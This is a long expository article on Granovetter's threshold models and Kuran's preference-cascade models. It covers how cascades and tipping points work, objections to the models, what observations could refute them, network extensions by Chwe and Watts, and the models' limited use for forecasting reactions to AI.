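# Testing Threshold and Preference-Cascade Models: Evidence, Objections and Their Use in AI Forecasting

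## How threshold and preference-cascade models work

Threshold models are a family of mathematical models, used mainly in sociology and economics, that describe choices in which each person's willingness to act depends on how many others have already acted. Examples include joining a strike and walking out of a dull lecture. Preference-cascade models belong to the same family but also assume that people hide what they think until it seems safe to show it. Both are relevant to whether anyone can tell in advance that a group that looks calm is about to change its mind in public.

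*Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey that uses the economists' name for these models, goes back to a 1954 paper by Herbert Simon, which predates the models' usual founding date. Simon asked whether a pollster could publish an accurate election forecast if the forecast changed how people voted. He concluded that it was possible, but that several different forecasts might each come true if voters believed them. In the early 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling showed how a neighbourhood can tip from mixed to segregated as households with differing tolerances leave one after another. The sociologist Mark Granovetter turned Schelling's idea of a threshold into a general account of crowds.

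### Thresholds and the rule that moves a crowd

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) models decisions with two options, where the costs and benefits of each depend on how many people choose it. His running example is a riot. The more people riot, the less likely the police are to arrest any one of them. People differ in how much they value safety and in how much they would enjoy rioting or believe in it. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining, as that person sees them, begin to exceed the costs. Someone with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls an instigator, will riot alone. Someone who would never join has a threshold of 100%.

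A person's threshold is a single number that reflects many factors, such as conviction, timidity, a criminal record or a job they would lose if arrested. Two people with the same threshold may therefore have nothing in common politically. A threshold also describes only conduct, so a woman with a threshold of thirty will join a strike once thirty colleagues have walked out, whether or not she thinks the strike is right.

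To get from individuals to the crowd, Granovetter needs the threshold distribution, written F(x): the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Let r(t) be the share who have acted by step t. Suppose 60% of a crowd has joined by step 2. At step 3 the rioters will be exactly those people whose thresholds are 60% or lower, because that is what having a threshold means. So

r(t+1) = F[r(t)].

The output of one step becomes the input of the next. Each new group of joiners may bring others to their thresholds, and this chain is a cascade. It halts when a step adds nobody, that is, when

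F(r) = r.

This level of participation is the equilibrium, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has joined and no one else's has been reached. On a graph, F(x) is a rising curve. Starting from zero, participation grows until the curve first meets the diagonal, where F(x) = x, and then stays at that level.

Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people in a square, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

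If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one participant. The instigator still breaks the window, but the next most willing people will join only after they see two rioters. In the notation above, counting heads, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so the process stops after its first step. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would describe the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, though the two crowds differ by one person.

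Average willingness is therefore a poor guide to what a group will do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the extreme example of a crowd of 100 in which everybody has a threshold of 1. Each person would join if just one other person acted, but nobody will go first, so nobody acts. Macy and Evtushenko's general condition for a complete cascade is that at every level of participation L, from zero up to one short of the whole group, more than L people must have thresholds of L or lower. The cascade stops at the first level where this condition fails.

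Granovetter also found that crowds with the same average threshold can behave very differently even when thresholds are normally distributed instead of artificially neat. He kept the average at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied only the standard deviation. When it is small, few people have thresholds low enough to start a riot. As it increases, the equilibrium number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2.

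| Crowd of 100 | Average threshold | Number who end up acting |
|---|---|---|
| One person at each threshold from 0 to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| The same, with the person at 1 replaced by one at 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| Everyone at 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation just under 12.2 | 25 | about 6 |
| Bell curve, standard deviation just over 12.2 | 25 | nearly 100 |

Chance differences in who turns up have similar effects. Suppose 1% of a large city's residents have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates a 37% chance that a crowd contains no instigator, and a 14% chance that it contains one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So at most one person riots in about half of all crowds. Because the same thresholds could also produce a riot of 100, two cities with identical populations could have very different histories of rioting.

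These examples prove that nearly identical groups can end up behaving very differently, but they don't show how often real groups do. They also assume that people act exactly when their thresholds are reached. Macy and Evtushenko replaced that trigger with a probability and let people drop out again. The probability is one half when participation equals a person's threshold, and it rises smoothly as participation grows. With a little of this randomness, most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's crowds vanished, because an occasional person who acts too soon can keep a cascade going where it would otherwise stop. The same randomness sometimes started a cascade in a crowd that otherwise had too few instigators. On their account, slightly erratic individuals can make a group easier to predict, at least when its members badly want to act.

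### Private and public preference

Granovetter recognized that people in a cascade may not want what it produces. He cites David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or even much want to do it, but could not say so without losing face in front of the others. Their thresholds for joining in were still low. An observer could learn from the interviews that the boys disliked the result, but not from their thresholds alone.

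The economist Timur Kuran modeled that gap in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989). Each person in the model has a private preference, which is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which is the one they express in front of others. When social pressure makes the two differ, the person is engaging in preference falsification. It happens outside dictatorships too. In *When People Don't Say What They Think* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tells of a friend who asked a senator she knew why he had voted against her confirmation to a government job. The senator wrote back: "Let's just say that more people supported you than voted for you."

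Kuran's setting is a country with a government and an opposition. Let x be a person's private preference, running from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and let S be the share of the population that the person expects to side openly with the opposition. Two things enter the decision about what to say in public. One is reputation: each side rewards its supporters, with camaraderie, protection or jobs, and rewards them better the more supporters it has. Write g(1 − S) for what the government's side offers and o(S) for what the opposition's side offers. The other is integrity, the discomfort of professing something one does not believe. Write N for the satisfaction a person takes from speaking honestly, which grows as the public position gets closer to the private one. The person sides openly with the opposition when

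o(S) + N(x) > g(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

Kuran deliberately leaves out a term for the good that a change of government would do, because one ordinary person's declaration has almost no effect on whether the government falls, and each person knows it.

That person's threshold is the value of S at which the two sides of the inequality are equal. Kuran's version explains where thresholds come from, and it separates two influences that Granovetter's single number combines. People who strongly favour the opposition in private have low thresholds because they find silence harder to bear. But thresholds also fall for everybody when the government gets worse at rewarding loyalty or punishing dissent, even if nobody has changed their mind. People in Kuran's model respond to the support they expect, whereas Granovetter's rioters respond to the rioters they see.

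As in Granovetter's crowds, the process runs until it reaches a level that sustains itself, though there may now be several. In one of Kuran's worked cases there are three: no open opposition, 20% and 100%. The middle one is precarious. If people come to expect that less than 20% will side with the opposition, some of those 20% think better of it, expectations drop, and open opposition shrinks to nothing. If they expect slightly more than 20%, the cascade carries everyone. Twenty per cent is the tipping point. (The shares are weighted by influence, so an army lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district.)

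A small event can therefore have a large effect if it moves expectations past the tipping point. A demonstration that the police fail to break up might do this, as might anything else that shows people how many of their neighbours have only pretended to support the government. In the preference cascade that follows, those who most dislike the government speak first, which makes it safer for the somewhat less hostile to speak, and within days people voice opinions they had hidden for years.

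Kuran also describes a case in which zero open opposition is the only self-sustaining level, so no shock to expectations, however large, has a lasting effect. In another case, a fifth of the population, again weighted by influence, privately backs the opposition without reservation, but nobody speaks because each of them would be speaking alone. Kuran compares such situations using a measure he calls revolutionary potential. It is the distance from present open opposition to the higher self-sustaining level, minus the distance to the tipping point, divided by the largest shift possible. For the case with a tipping point at 20%, this gives (1 − 0.2)/1 = 0.8. Where there is no other self-sustaining level, it gives 0.

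Open opposition is zero in both of those countries, so Kuran argues that an observer who sees only public conduct cannot tell them apart. The measure can be computed in theory, but doing so requires knowing the rewards and punishments people face and their private preferences, which they have good reason to hide. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran extended the argument to the fall of the East European governments in 1989 and concluded that political revolutions would continue to take the world by surprise.

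People may still misrepresent their preferences during a preference cascade. Once the opposition dominates, people face pressure to support it, and late joiners may privately prefer the old order but pretend otherwise. When the whole population ends up backing the revolution, some of those backers have private preferences close to 0. Kuran uses this to explain why new revolutionary governments so often turn on their own supporters, whose sincerity they cannot check.

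### What people know about one another

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people privately hold a view and each wrongly believes that few others do. A boring lecture, one of Granovetter's examples, can illustrate this. Suppose that 90 of the 100 people in the hall would like to leave, but each of them sees the other 99 sitting still. Each knows that she is staying only out of politeness but assumes that everyone else is interested. Granovetter, who credits the term to the sociologist Robert Merton, applies it to villagers who adopt family planning and keep quiet about it, so that their neighbours don't know that their own thresholds have been passed.

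Suppose an organiser sends each listener a private message saying that 90 people want to go. Everybody now has the right number, but a shy listener may still stay in her seat because she does not know that the others received the message too. She therefore has no particular reason to expect them to move. If the chairman instead reads the number aloud, everyone hears it and can see everyone else hearing it. The number is then common knowledge, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that she knows it, and so on without end.

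The difference between the message and the announcement matters most when people must act on expectations. A listener who waits until she has seen ten people walk out doesn't need common knowledge. But if she has to judge beforehand whether ten people will walk out, she needs some idea of what those people think everyone else will do. In Kuran's terms, the private message corrects her beliefs about other people's private preferences, while the announcement is much more likely to raise S, the share of people she expects to act.

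### Four objections, and the interest for AI forecasters

Critics of these models, and in places their inventors, have raised four objections. First, nobody can observe a threshold directly, because it is a disposition, and Granovetter concedes that dispositions are hard to measure with confidence before the behaviour occurs. Second, thresholds are not fixed. The same person may have a different one for every riot, and the arrival of the police can change it halfway through. Third, people do not see what everyone else is doing, whereas the basic model has each person respond to the whole crowd. Fourth, a theorist can use hidden preferences to explain any outcome after the fact, attributing a sudden uprising to concealed anger and continued quiet to anger that is still concealed.

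Threshold models interest people who forecast how the public, politicians or researchers will react to advances in AI, because people who are quiet now might be hiding worry that could surface quickly. Another reason is a well-known argument that AI will have no "fire alarm", meaning no event that makes it acceptable for everyone to show alarm at once. Forecasters can use the models to describe how hidden worry might surface, but whether they can do more than that depends on how well the models hold up when tested.

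## What the models predict and what would refute them

Once the threshold distribution is known, Granovetter's model predicts a definite level at which participation will stop. An observer who doesn't know the distribution can make the model fit almost any record. Suppose she counts 1 person acting, then 3, then 10, then 40, and then no more. Expressing F as a number of people, she can set F(1) = 3, F(3) = 10, F(10) = 40 and F(40) = 40, and the model reproduces her record perfectly. She could do the same for any record that rises and then levels off, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for the model.

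Some records would contradict the model whatever F was. If participation stops at 40 and thresholds don't change, it has to stay at 40, because exactly 40 people have thresholds of 40 or lower. A crowd that stalls for an hour and then starts growing again, with no change in its surroundings, is therefore evidence against the basic model, and so is a crowd that shrinks. Both tests assume fixed thresholds, but Granovetter claims only that in many situations thresholds stay the same long enough for the process to reach equilibrium. If an analyst explains every surprising record by a change in thresholds, no record can refute the model.

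### The conditions Granovetter set

Granovetter says the model has "in effect" been falsified if all or most thresholds are at 0% or 100%. People at 0% act whatever others do, and people at 100% never act, so nobody's behaviour depends on anyone else's. The equation still gives the right answer, because F has the same value at every level below 100%, and participation jumps to that value in one step and stays there. But simply counting the people willing to act would have given the same answer.

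He gives no figure for "most", which matters because a cascade can still occur when four-fifths of a group ignore everyone else. For example, a group of 100 might contain 40 people with a threshold of 0, 40 who would never join, and 20 whose thresholds run from 40 to 59, one person at each. The first 40 prompt the person with a threshold of 40 to join, which prompts the person with a threshold of 41, and so on until 60 people are participating. A third of them joined because of the cascade.

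The model also needs modification when a person joins at one level of participation and leaves at a higher one. Granovetter's definition of a threshold assumes that the net benefit of joining turns positive at some level of participation and stays positive at all higher levels, though it may otherwise rise and fall. He gives two examples that break this assumption. A visitor to an unfamiliar town avoids an empty restaurant, would happily eat in a half-full one, and walks past when the queue is too long. A cautious rioter joins when half the crowd has joined but leaves once participation passes 90%, fearing that so large a riot will bring reprisals.

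If some people leave when the crowd gets too large, participation may never settle. Suppose 95 of 100 people are willing to riot once half the crowd has joined, but 20 of the 95 leave whenever more than 90 are rioting. Participation reaches 95, then drops to 75 when the 20 leave, then returns to 95 when they judge it safe again. Granovetter suggests that if participation swings back and forth while costs and benefits seem stable, some people probably have an upper limit as well as a lower one. *On-off Threshold Models of Social Contagion* (2012) gives each person one threshold for switching on and another for switching off. If the thresholds and the network of contacts stay fixed, behaviour in that model eventually either stays constant or repeats in a cycle. This extension makes the theory harder to refute, because it can predict the swings that would have refuted the simple version.

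Granovetter doesn't count misjudging how many others have joined as a refutation, since a consistent error merely shifts the threshold that matters in practice.

### Umbrellas in the rain

The hardest case for any test is a common shock, an outside event to which many people respond at once without influencing one another. In an example Granovetter takes from the sociologist Max Weber, people along a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time when a shower starts. They are reacting to the rain and would do the same on an empty street.

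Suppose 20 people differ in how much they mind getting wet. When it starts to rain, one opens an umbrella at the first drop, another a few seconds later, and within a minute all 20 are covered. If an observer takes each person's threshold to be the number of umbrellas already up when that person acted, the thresholds run from 0 to 19. The observer could easily mistake this for a cascade in which each person's action triggers the next, when they were all responding to the rain.

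The two explanations make different predictions about what would have happened without the person who opened first. If the others were waiting for one another, nobody would have opened an umbrella, but if they were responding to the rain, 19 umbrellas would still have gone up. The timing of umbrellas in a single shower therefore cannot distinguish the explanations, however exact the record. Testing them requires finding or creating a case in which the number of umbrellas changes while the rain does not, or the reverse.

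Granovetter adds that Weber's example is not purely a case of people reacting to the rain on their own, because some people on the street surely take their cue from others. A person can also have a threshold without other people being the main influence on her. Someone in poor health who is wearing a dry-clean-only suit has strong reasons of her own to open an umbrella, which the model represents as a low threshold. So a shock and a cascade can work together. The rain lowers everybody's threshold, and the people whose thresholds fall to zero open their umbrellas, which leads a few more people to open theirs.

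In such mixed cases, the model can still separate influence from independent responses to the shock. F(0), measured after the shock, is the share who would act if nobody else did. The equilibrium is the share who end up acting, and the difference between the two is the contribution of influence. If 70 people in 100 would have opened an umbrella alone and 80 end up doing so, influence accounts for 10. F(0) is hard to estimate because in most real episodes no one can observe what people would have done alone.

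Adoption curves have the same ambiguity. The spread of a new technology often follows an S-shape, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on tipping points, describes several ways this curve can arise. In the oldest account, people differ in how soon they adopt new things, and their adoption times have a bell-shaped distribution. The management scientist Frank Bass got a similar curve from a model in which peer influence spreads adoption like an infection. Normally distributed thresholds also produce an S-curve. Researchers therefore learn very little from an S-curve about whether people influenced each other.

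### How sensitive the forecast is

Granovetter's bell-curve crowd, with its average threshold of 25, jumps from about 6 rioters to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. When the standard deviation is small, the curve F crosses the diagonal three times, and a crowd starting from zero stops at the lowest crossing. As the standard deviation grows, the two lower crossings move towards each other. At about 12.2 they merge near 6, where the curve just touches the diagonal. Any further increase lifts the curve above the diagonal there, and participation rises to nearly 100.

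When thresholds have a standard deviation of 12, an average of 5.7 people in 100 have thresholds of 6 or lower. That is too few for the riot to grow past 6 people, and it stops at about 4. At 12.5, the average is 6.4, less than one person more, but just enough for the riot to spread to the entire crowd. Granovetter could find no obvious sociological reason for the jump. He observed that the change would look so insignificant beside its effect that nobody would name it as the cause.

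However, the result depends on thresholds following a bell curve, and nobody has established that real ones do. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) criticises this assumption because, with normal distributions cut off at 0 and 100%, the model usually predicts that either nobody or everybody will act, which the paper calls unrealistic. Many strikes and protests draw only some people, which counts against the model with normally distributed thresholds but not against the model with other distributions. The paper's solution is to derive a broader distribution from people's contacts with their neighbours.

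The outcome is also sensitive to sampling. More than half of Granovetter's random crowds, drawn from a city with equal numbers of people at every threshold, end with one rioter or none. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) gives the complete set of probabilities for a similar case, in which one instigator is always present and the other thresholds are drawn at random. If every threshold is equally likely, the average final share taking part is about √(π/2N) in a group of N, or roughly 12 people out of 100.

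By his formula, the instigator in a crowd of 100 riots alone 37% of the time and recruits only one other person 14% of the time, while all 100 riot just 1% of the time. The domino crowd, with exactly one person at each threshold, is therefore a very unrepresentative draw from its own population. In a crowd of 10,000, the average share who riot falls to about 1.25%. Equal numbers at every threshold put F exactly on the diagonal, so any level of participation could be an equilibrium, and small gaps in the thresholds decide where the process stops.

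*Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2026) models a committed bloc in a population where everyone else's thresholds come from a symmetric, hump-shaped distribution centred on 50%. The tipping point is a bloc of one-ninth of the population. In a very large population, participation stops at about 17% if the bloc is 10%, but everyone joins if it is 12%. With a bloc of exactly one-ninth, participation stalls at a quarter in about half of populations, and everyone joins in the other half.

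The band of uncertainty around the tipping point narrows in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the population size. The limiting formula implies that the chance of a complete cascade rises from 5% to 95% as the committed bloc grows by about 1.3 percentage points in a population of 10,000, or by about 0.13 points in a population of a million. These widths are approximate, because the simulated curves still differed visibly from the formula at ten million people. Outside the band, anyone who knew the size of the bloc and the threshold distribution could forecast the result with confidence, but the distribution is hard to know.

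### What a calm group reveals

Suppose a group has been stable for years with a share r of its members acting. That level is an equilibrium, so an observer knows that F(r) = r. A careful record of how the group reached r also gives her F at the lower levels it passed through. For higher levels, she knows only that F is at least r, because F never falls. The tipping point, if there is one, is the next level above r at which F crosses the diagonal from below, and she has no observations there.

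The mathematics of finite crowds makes the same point without assuming a large population. Fontanari (2026), in *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*, gives the probability that a cascade begun by one instigator in a group of N stops at exactly k people:

P(k) = C(N−1, k−1) · Q(k) · [1 − F(k/N)]^(N−k),

where C(N−1, k−1) counts the possible groups of recruits and Q(k) is the probability that a given group can recruit itself in an unbroken sequence. Q(k) depends on F only at levels below k/N. The last factor is the probability that nobody else joins, and it depends on F at k/N itself. No value of F above k/N appears anywhere in the expression. Two populations that differ only in their higher thresholds are therefore equally likely to stall at k, and seeing a stall there gives no reason to favour one over the other.

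Two crowds of 100 people illustrate this. Each includes six people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. In crowd A, the other 94 people have thresholds from 7 to 100, with one person at each value. In crowd B, the other 94 all have thresholds of 60 or more.

| Number acting | People in A with thresholds this low | People in B with thresholds this low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
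| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 30 | 30 | 6 |
| 59 | 59 | 6 |

Both crowds grow from one participant to six and stop, because nobody has a threshold of 6. Complete records of the two events would be identical. Suppose a passer-by from outside the hundred then joins each crowd, making seven. In crowd A, the person with a threshold of 7 joins. That makes eight, so the person with a threshold of 8 joins, and so on up to the person with a threshold of 100. In crowd B, nobody else joins, and it would take at least 54 outsiders to get anyone else to join.

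The outwardly calm countries that Kuran compared pose the same problem. An analyst who infers hidden fragility from a country's silence makes the same mistake as one who infers contentment.

Granovetter compares thresholds to demand schedules in economics, which state how much a person would buy at every possible price. Economists seldom observe these schedules directly either, but each price change reveals another part of the schedule. A disturbance would play the same role for thresholds. If 10 people once protested, nobody joined them and all 10 went home, an observer learns that 10 was not enough on that occasion. Several failed protests of different sizes provide more evidence about where a tipping point lies than decades of quiet do, provided thresholds have not shifted in between. Comparable groups that stalled at different levels can provide similar evidence.

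### Randomness that makes outcomes easier to predict

The stall at six also depends on nobody ever acting out of turn. In the noisy crowds that Macy and Evtushenko simulated, a person with threshold T, facing participation L, acts in each round with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where m sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. With T and L in percentages and m = 0.2, someone 10 points short of their threshold acts about 12% of the time, and someone 25 points short less than 1% of the time. Across all possible distances the average rate of error is 3%.

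They drew thresholds for 100 groups of 100 people from a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 12.2, the knife-edge case. (They attribute this set-up to Granovetter, whose own calculation with random crowds used the uniform population.) With strict thresholds, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled, so the final level varied between groups with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. With noise, every group reached 100% within about 25 rounds. They then tried a cruder kind of noise, in which people followed a sharp threshold but disobeyed it 3% of the time. Groups again escaped the stalls, so the errors mattered rather than the smoothness of the curve. Accidental dropouts do little harm when most people want to act, because someone who leaves by mistake soon finds participation well above her threshold and returns.

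This result depends on group size and motivation. In groups of 10, the standard deviation after 100 rounds was 21 points with noise and 27 without. The gain was small because small groups have larger gaps in their thresholds and fewer people to bridge them by accident. Groups of 1,000 reached full participation in about 10 rounds. When thresholds were higher on average, noise made outcomes harder to predict, because it started cascades in some groups that were short of instigators but not in others. In the uniform crowds with one threshold missing, noise only modestly reduced the standard deviation from the 31 points produced by strict behaviour.

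Granovetter and Kuran give different reasons for thinking that cascades are unpredictable, and Macy and Evtushenko weaken only Granovetter's. In his crowds, a forecaster may know everyone's threshold and still go wrong because one person more or fewer turned up. Macy and Evtushenko's simulations show that this source of surprise depends heavily on people obeying their thresholds exactly, which is an implausible assumption. In Kuran's argument, the forecaster goes wrong because she doesn't know the thresholds. *Now out of Never* attributes the surprise of 1989 to East Europeans who had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. The simulations don't test Kuran's argument, because the modellers chose the distribution from which the thresholds were drawn.

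But if people behave this noisily, crowds A and B won't look alike for long. In crowd A, a person with threshold 10 who sees six others acting will join in about three rounds out of ten, so participation soon rises above six and fluctuates there. In crowd B, a person with threshold 60 would join about twice in 100,000 rounds. Under those conditions, a long, steady calm is evidence for crowd B. The more erratic people are, the more an observer can learn by waiting, because people more often join before their thresholds are met and show whether others will follow. How much she learns depends on how noisy real people are, and Macy and Evtushenko chose their noise level rather than measuring it.

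The models therefore support a narrower claim than "unpredictable in principle." A forecaster who knows the thresholds will still fail close to a tipping point, especially in small groups, and one who doesn't know them may fail whether or not a tipping point is near.

### Three tests that are easy to confuse

People who say that the evidence supports threshold models may mean that individuals respond to how many others have acted, that the models fit past episodes, or that they predict new ones. These are separate claims, and a model can pass a test of one while failing a test of another.

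To test whether people respond to numbers, researchers change how many others act, keep everything else the same, and see whether behaviour changes. A clear response rules out Granovetter's case of thresholds at 0% and 100%, but it does not establish that a cascade is possible. Suppose each additional participant in a group of 100 makes everybody else half a percentage point more likely to join. One newcomer then leads to about half a person joining on average, which leads to about another quarter, and so on, for a total of about two people including the newcomer. Participation grows little even though everyone in the group is open to influence. For a cascade to grow, each new participant must bring in more than one other on average, at least for a while.

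Fitting past data is a much weaker test, because F can take any shape that fits the data. For example, the sociologist Seymour Spilerman studied racial disorders in American cities from 1961 to 1968 and found that the best predictor of their number and severity was the absolute size of a city's black population. Spilerman reasoned that individual dispositions were the same everywhere and added up, so more people meant more disorder. Granovetter suggested instead that each incident drew a separate crowd, with perhaps a 10% chance that its mix of thresholds would produce a large riot. A city with one incident would then have a 90% chance of avoiding a large riot, and a city with ten incidents only a 35% chance. Both explanations fit the correlation, but only Granovetter's involves thresholds.

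To test whether the model predicts new cases, a researcher estimates thresholds in some groups, fixes the estimates, and forecasts what other groups will do. Granovetter cites an early attempt with Korean villages. The forecasts must be compared with those of a model that ignores social influence, because people may act alike for a shared reason, as when they open umbrellas in the rain. A single failed forecast proves little if the group was near its tipping point, but the model can still be tested against the frequency of outcomes across many crowds. If every threshold is equally likely and one instigator is always present, Fontanari's formula implies that everyone will riot in about 1 of every 100 crowds of 100 people. Observing this in 30 of every 100 such crowds would refute that combination of assumptions, even though nobody could have predicted which 30 they would be.

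The most demanding version is a forecast of an intervention's effect, such as how many people will follow if one more joins, or how many will stay at home if the first few never come. A common shock and a cascade may give the same forecast for an undisturbed group, but their forecasts for an intervention differ, as do those for crowds A and B. To make such a forecast, the researcher must know thresholds at levels of participation the group has never reached. Much of the empirical work therefore consists of attempts to recover thresholds from records, elicit them in laboratories or shift them in the field.

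## When people cannot see what everyone else is doing

Granovetter's equation assumes that at each step everyone responds to the total number of people taking part, so everyone has to know that number. Granovetter calls this an assumption of complete connectedness and concedes that it often fails. His example is the 1965 riot in Watts, a district of Los Angeles. Margaret Stark and her colleagues found that it consisted of more than 1,850 separate riot actions, spread over five days and a wide area, so nobody taking part could have known how many others were rioting. Strikers at scattered sites and dissidents under a censored press also lack this information.

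### Friends who count double, and people who miscount

Granovetter imagines a person whose friends influence her twice as much as strangers do. Her threshold is 50%, and 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting. If she weighted everyone equally, she would stay out. But she has 20 friends in the crowd, and 15 of them have joined. Counting each friend twice, she sees 15 × 2 + 33 = 63 rioters and 5 × 2 + 47 = 57 others. She therefore perceives 63/120, or 52.5%, of the crowd as rioting, and she joins.

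The same weighting can stop a riot from spreading through the domino crowd, which has one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. In most of the versions that Granovetter's team simulated, the most common result was a single rioter instead of 100. Suppose everyone knows 20 others, and the person with a threshold of 1% is not a friend of the instigator. She perceives one rioter in a weighted crowd of 120, or 0.8%, so she doesn't join. This happens about four times in five. The outcome changed much less in the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, where friendships rarely led to more than five or ten rioters.

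People also miscount, and Granovetter distinguishes three ways they do it. The first is misjudging how many people are rioting. A uniform error is harmless. If the error varies with the threshold, as in Granovetter's example of radicals who overestimate a riot and conservatives who underestimate it, an analyst who knows the pattern can correct for it. The correction can matter a great deal, because such errors spread out people's effective thresholds. In the bell-curve crowd, raising the standard deviation by 5%, from 12 to 12.6, would be enough to turn a small riot into a nearly universal one. Random errors are harder to handle, and Granovetter says only that the stability of the equilibrium then becomes especially important.

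In the second case, people who have acted keep quiet about it, like the villagers who hide their use of family planning. Granovetter thinks the model is still useful here because it shows a policymaker what is holding adoption back. The equation must then use the visible share of participants instead of the actual share.

The third case is coarse perception. Someone with a threshold of 17% may not be able to tell 15% from 20%, so he joins at 15%, the lowest level that looks to him like 17%. Coarse perception can keep a cascade going. Crowd A in the previous section stalled at six because nobody had a threshold of 6. It would have continued to the end if the person with a threshold of 7 had been unable to tell six rioters from seven.

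### Knowing what other people know

Granovetter's rioters react to what they see, whether or not they see it accurately. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1999) models people who decide by working out what others will do. Each person tells her contacts her threshold and acts only if she is certain that enough others will. Where several outcomes are consistent with everyone's reasoning, Chwe assumes the one with the most participation. His thresholds include the person herself, so a threshold of three means she needs two companions. The numbers below count only companions.

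Chwe (2003), in *Rational Ritual*, illustrates the idea with four people, each of whom will protest if two others do. Suppose first that these people, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, form a square. Ana and Cleo each talk to Ben and Dev, but Ana and Cleo never talk to each other, and neither do Ben and Dev.

Ana knows that she, Ben and Dev are all willing, which is enough people. But Ben also talks to Cleo, and Ana knows nothing about Cleo. If Cleo would never protest, Ben would know of only one willing companion, Ana, and would stay at home. Ana can't rule that out, so she can't count on Ben or, for the same reason, on Dev, and she stays at home. The other three reason in the same way, so nobody protests.

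If one link moves so that Ana, Ben and Cleo all talk to one another and Dev talks only to Cleo, the network becomes what Chwe calls a kite. Ana knows that Ben and Cleo are willing, and that each knows the other is willing. All three protest. Dev has heard only from Cleo and stays at home.

| | Square | Kite |
|---|---|---|
| Links | 4 | 4 |
| People who know that enough others are willing | 4 | 3 |
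| People who protest | 0 | 3 |

More people in the square than in the kite know that a protest could succeed, yet nobody in the square acts. In the kite, three people protest, and their willingness to do so is common knowledge among them. Under Granovetter's rule, nobody protests in either network, because nobody has a threshold of 0 and so nobody goes first.

In Chwe's model, the four people in the square protest after a short delay. News travels one link further in each period, and nobody in the square is more than two links from anyone else, so by the second period all four know enough to protest. In larger networks the delay can be much longer.

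Chwe's reasoning changes Granovetter's best-known result. In the crowd with one person at threshold 0, nobody at 1 and two people at 2, the riot stops at one person because the two are each waiting for the other. If those two know each other's thresholds and both know about the instigator, they can join together, since each will then have two companions. The three rioters are enough to bring in the person with a threshold of 3, and the riot reaches 100. Chwe concludes that the extreme sensitivity to people with low thresholds depends heavily on the assumption that communication never runs both ways.

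Some of the fragility remains. *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game* (De Jaegher, 2009) gives the example of ten people, of whom one needs one companion, another needs two, and so on up to eight, while the last two need nine each. No smaller group can act, so all ten have to agree at once. Granovetter's warning about averages also still applies, since the people in the square and the kite have identical thresholds.

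A person's position in the network can also change how many others she effectively waits for. De Jaegher describes someone who needs only one companion and hears that a second person is willing. But the second person needs two companions, so the first must find out about a third before she can rely on the second, and she behaves as if her own threshold were 2.

The evidence on close friends fits Chwe's account only loosely. Doug McAdam studied volunteers for Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Those with a strong tie to another potential participant were more likely to take part, while weak ties made no difference. Chwe argues that this is because close friends tend to share friends, so their willingness becomes common knowledge, whereas acquaintances mostly have separate circles. But when McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen later included membership of organisations in the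 analysis, the effect of strong ties disappeared. Chwe replies that membership and strong ties may both indicate a group in which everyone knows that the others want to take part. This is hard to test on the existing data, but he proposes asking participants whether their friends who took part knew one another. A survey of East German demonstrators by Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern had asked only whether people had friends who participated.

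People in Chwe's model also tell the truth about their thresholds, which people in Kuran's model avoid doing. De Jaegher notes that even a friend's promise to act is weak evidence, because someone who has no intention of acting loses nothing by encouraging others. Barbera and Jackson (2019), in *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information*, find that talking to others can help or hinder an uprising, depending on people's prior beliefs, how alike their preferences are and how many contacts they have. They add that people are more likely to meet others who share their preferences, so a dissident whose friends are all dissidents learns little from them about the rest of the country.

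### Counting contacts instead of the crowd

Many network models drop this reasoning about other minds and go back to counting, but each person counts only those of her own contacts who have acted. The usual starting point is Duncan Watts's 2002 model, in which each person's threshold is a share of her contacts. *Local cascades induced global contagion* describes his three classes: innovators act unprompted, vulnerable people need one contact to act first, and stable people need more than one. Two people with the same threshold can be in different classes. At 20%, someone with five contacts needs one of them to act and is vulnerable, while someone with 20 contacts needs four and is stable.

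When only a handful of people in a large, sparse network have acted, hardly anyone has two active contacts, so a cascade has to spread through vulnerable people, who will act after just one contact does. Well-connected people are harder to move. *Heuristic Strategies for Persuader Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks* reports Watts's finding that networks resist cascades better when some people have many more contacts than others. Uneven thresholds make networks less resistant.

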